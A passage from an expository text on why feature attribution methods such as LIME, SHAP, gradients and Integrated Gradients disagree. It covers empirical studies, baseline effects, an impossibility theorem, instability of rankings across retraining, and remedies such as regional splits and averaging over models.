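The top two features are 1 and 2 in A, and 2 and 3 in B. Feature 2 is negative in both but ranks second in A and first in B. Across all four features, A and B rank two of the six pairs in opposite order (1 and 2, 1 and 3). Ranking by signed value instead of size would raise the rank correlation to 0.8, because feature 2 would then come last in both.

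The measures are on different scales. With seven features and $k = 5$, any two explanations share at least three of their top five features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement, 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, 0.14 on rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial when the correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. Their rule therefore counts a rank agreement of 0.5 as a non-trivial disagreement, although it is far above chance, but not a feature agreement of 0.75, which is barely above chance.

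### Six methods on four datasets

The 2024 version of Krishna and colleagues' study compares LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The data are COMPAS (records of criminal defendants, with seven features), a German credit dataset with 20 features, news sentences and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, so sampling noise should explain little of their results.

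For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second.

We would expect that split from the definitions, and it also appears in the rent model from the first section. For a flat of 60 square metres with a balcony, the gradient is 10 for floor area and 50 for the balcony. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 600 for floor area and 50 for the balcony, which reverses the ranking. Both calculations are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the gradient times the input measures a contribution relative to zero.

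Rank agreement on the top 11 words of the news sentences was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict because it gives no credit for a word that ranks fourth in one explanation and fifth in the other. A version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks showed less disagreement on COMPAS.

On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both hide whole regions of the picture, so they differ mainly in how they weight the subsets of regions. A photograph also usually has only a few regions to rank. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

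Methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so methods may make different errors. The pattern could also arise without error, because even exact summaries can disagree when features interact, and a neural network can represent more interactions. Increasing the number of features from 7 to 128 did not drastically change the overall level of disagreement.

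In most of the 15 pairs, the two methods differ in several design choices. For example, KernelSHAP replaces features with values from the data and divides the whole prediction among the features, while SmoothGrad averages slopes near the input without removing any features. The study therefore measures how often a user of popular methods will face conflicting results, but it can't show which choice is responsible.

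### How people chose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people, about half of them from universities. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is, because the researchers hand-picked the examples. The paper is also inconsistent about how they did this. According to the main text, they chose examples with high disagreement, but according to the appendix, they chose those with the highest rank correlation.

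When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Intuition is a particularly poor guide if the aim is to find faults, because the explanation of a faulty model should look odd.

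Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure of fidelity to the model. The paper's figure of 86% for people who use ad hoc rules or are unsure is therefore twelve of these fourteen participants.

The two who measured fidelity had the most principled answer, but it requires choosing a fidelity measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular data, points out that there are so many that a user is still unsure how to proceed. Removal-based scores also favour methods that share their removal rule, as the previous section showed.

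### How much is due to the baseline

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS, then looked for its cause in simulated data with known effects. In their running example, the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ has a mean of 2. If the network has learned this formula and the input has $X_2 = 2$, the attribution to $X_2$ is 1 using the gradient, 2 using the gradient times the input, and 0 using Integrated Gradients with the mean as baseline.

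In their main simulations, Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's attributions across 1,000 test inputs with its true effects, rather than comparing rankings. Correlation ignores any constant shift or change of scale. With standardised inputs, most methods correlated well with the true effects and so with one another. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network. The gradient times the input also did worse on curved effects. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement.

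The correlation hides the difference that a user sees. In the rent model, one flat's floor area scores 600 with a baseline of zero and 20 with a baseline flat of 58 square metres. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly across many flats, but for this flat, floor area ranks above the balcony, which scores 50, with the first baseline and below it with the second.

The simulations also had no correlated features or interactions, which Herbinger and colleagues regard as the two main sources of disagreement, so the simulations could not show how much either contributes. When effects are additive and features are independent, the methods differ in little except the baseline.

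In another test, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and each method had to identify those 10. The gradient and SmoothGrad did this almost perfectly when the effects were linear, although they had done no better than chance at estimating local contributions. An important feature whose value equals the baseline can contribute nothing to a prediction but still have a nonzero slope.

### What the impossibility theorem says

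Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can answer such questions about a model's behaviour near an input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: this is the summing property, measured from the average output over a baseline distribution.
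- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Choose an input, a feature, a small interval around that feature's value, and two behaviours that the model might show there, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of deciding correctly for each behaviour, in both cases for the least favourable model. If the class of models is rich enough and the baseline distribution reaches outside the interval, then

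$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives one half for each, so no way of reading the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0, and the interval 0.9 to 1.1. All three of these models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

| Model | From 0 to 0.9 | From 0.9 to 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
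| A | rises to 0.9 | keeps rising | 1 |
| B | rises to 1.1 | falls | 1 |
| C | rises to 1 | stays flat | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, so every complete method returns 1 for all three models. Although the methods agree, a user still can't tell from the score whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The general proof uses models like these, which match any chosen behaviour near the input and are shaped elsewhere to produce any chosen attribution.

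Marginal SHAP, baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks this kind of linearity when features are dependent, because it can credit a feature whose own function is zero. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME. It doesn't cover linear models either, because their slope is the same everywhere, whereas the slope of a network built from ReLU units can change away from the input.

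Later papers describe the theorem differently. Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, although Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that the two cannot coexist. The theorem applies to each method separately and does not address disagreement between methods, but Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement unavoidable. A function with a few linear pieces is enough for the theorem to apply, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes it as a result about complex functions with many. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives its own impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for scores given to groups of features.

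The theorem is about the worst case, so the problem may be less common in the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. The first is a calculation for the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If $n = 2$ and the baseline values are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The two have opposite signs when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

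This error rate is between 25% and 50% if the baseline average of $x^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1 and the baseline values average zero, as they do in standardised data. The paper gives only the first condition, which is not sufficient. For $n = 2$, a single baseline at 0.8 meets it, but the signs differ only 2% of the time. A baseline close to the input makes the attribution a better guide to what happens near the input.

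Bilodeau and colleagues provide the other evidence, from networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution had indicated the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

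These results are evidence against using a score to predict what would happen if a feature changed. The scores can still be valid for their defined purpose, which is to divide the difference between a prediction and a reference among the features. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Changing the features and running the model is a more reliable way to learn what a change would do. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small but real effect more than 90% of the time, under an assumption about how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

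### When retraining changes the ranking

Caraker and colleagues keep the attribution method fixed and vary the model. They consider three requirements for ranking features by global importance scores, such as mean absolute SHAP values. The ranking should be faithful, meaning it follows the scores of the model in question; stable, meaning it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce; and complete, meaning it ranks every pair of features without ties.

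No ranking of features can be complete, stable and faithful to each model's scores if retraining can reverse the order of two features' scores. Suppose one model scores feature 1 higher and another scores feature 2 higher. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so the ranking contradicts one model's scores.

The two features from the SHAP section that match 90% of the time show how this can happen. If both predict the outcome equally well, one training run may produce a model that returns feature 1 and the next a model that returns feature 2. The mean absolute scores are:

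| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| returns feature 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.34 and 0.20 |
| returns feature 2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.20 and 0.34 |

Conditional removal narrows the gap, but the order of the features still flips between the two models. If the features always had the same value, conditional SHAP would give them equal scores in both models. That ranking would be faithful and stable, but it wouldn't put either feature first.

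How uneven the scores are depends on the type of model. They are most uneven for the Lasso, as in the earlier gene example, while a large random forest spreads its splits almost evenly. At a correlation of 0.9, an idealised formula predicts that boosted trees use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the others. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for trees of depth 6, so the formula greatly overstates the effect.

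In their survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable across retrainings in 68%. This instability differs from what Krishna and colleagues measured, because it involves only one attribution method. It also differs from the variation between repeated KernelSHAP runs on one fixed model. The explanations of both models in the table are correct. The instability matters to a scientist who wants to know which feature predicts the outcome in general, but much less to an applicant who wants to know how the bank's current model reached its decision.

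### Tracing a disagreement before reporting it

Since the choices behind a method are known, a user can often find out why two explanations differ. A reasonable order of checks is:

1. Repeat each calculation with new random seeds. If the scores vary as much between seeds as between methods, increase the number of samples first.
2. Make sure that both methods explain the same model, input and output, on the same scale.
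3. Make sure that they score the same features, for example regions in both cases and not regions in one and pixels in the other.
4. Give both the same removal rule, including the baseline or the background data. If either uses a surrogate model, check how it was trained.
5. Compute both summaries from the same values of the game.

Changing one design choice at a time shows which change removes the disagreement between two methods. The answer can depend on the order of the changes, because the choices interact. If two programs still differ when every choice matches and sampling error is negligible, one of them probably has a bug.

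This procedure finds the cause of a disagreement because the scores follow from the design choices, but it doesn't show which method is better. If the removal rule is the cause, both explanations may be correct, and the user has to decide which question to ask. Krishna and colleagues likewise recommend defining the goal of an explanation before choosing a method.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that readers of a study can make such comparisons. It covers the assumptions needed to compute and interpret an attribution, including the five choices in their scheme. They base it on a review of 105 works, which is good evidence that authors leave important choices unstated but can't show that readers of a completed checklist make better decisions. Even with completed checklists, two studies could report opposite rankings, though readers would at least know why.

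### Regions where methods agree

Herbinger and colleagues try to remove the disagreement. Their method, GRANITE, divides the inputs into regions, much as a decision tree does, and computes the explanations separately in each. It chooses the splits that minimize the difference between two selected explanations.

In the earlier example, $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, the pure effect of feature 1 was zero and its full effect was $3x_1x_2$. Splitting the data by $x_2$, which is −1 or 1, makes both effects $3x_1$ where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$. If $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the split reduces the squared gap between the pure and full effects, averaged over inputs and summed over features 1 and 2, from 18 to 0. Splitting on $x_3$ likewise removes the gap between marginal and conditional removal of feature 4, because $x_3$ is then constant in each region and knowing $x_4$ adds no information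 about it.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that the gap between two summaries is a weighted sum of interaction effects, so a split that removes the interactions also removes the gap. However, the scores then measure only effects within each region. Feature 2 now scores zero in every region, although it determines whether feature 1 raises or lowers the output. Only the split shows this, so a report that leaves out the split would be misleading.

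Methods can also agree simply because the regions are too small. If every region contained a single input, each input would be compared only with itself, and every method would give every feature a score of zero. Herbinger and colleagues therefore want few regions, with boundaries that people can understand. If a few simple regions remove most of the disagreement, they are informative about the model because they show where the interactions and dependencies are.

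### Averaging explanations

Averaging works well when the explanations estimate the same quantity. For example, the mean of ten KernelSHAP runs with the same background data is less noisy than one run. Averaging different methods is harder to justify. In the rent model, averaging the gradient and the gradient times the input gives 305 for floor area, which mixes a price per square metre with a price. Marginal and conditional SHAP have the same units, but if the model ignores a feature, its marginal score is zero and the average is half its conditional score, which can't be used to answer either of the two audit questions described earlier.

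Caraker and colleagues average over models instead. Their procedure, DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. If the average gap between two features is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation across models is $\sigma$, the number of models they recommend is

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

which leaves about a 5% chance of the wrong order if the gaps are roughly normally distributed. When the gap is half its standard deviation, that takes 11 models. When two features are equally important, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough. Their averages will still differ slightly in any finite sample, so the user has to test the difference and report a tie if it is too small.

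For the two models in the table, the averaged marginal scores are both 0.25. These scores describe the training procedure fairly, but they don't describe either model, since each ignores one of the features. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, discussed earlier, would combine the models before measuring importance, so the scores would at least describe a model that someone could use.

### Training a model so that explanations agree

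A developer could also penalize disagreement between two attribution methods during training. This can work by making the model simpler, since attribution methods have less to disagree about when a model has fewer interactions. Consistent with this, Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was no stronger for logistic regression than for neural networks, and sometimes weaker. However, the simpler model may be less accurate if the outcome depends on interactions.

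The agreement would then apply to the new model and would not show which explanation of the old one was right. Training can also change explanations while barely changing predictions, as it did in Frye and colleagues' census experiment. A model trained to make two methods agree should therefore also be checked with a third method not used in training, and with direct tests that change a feature and rerun the model.
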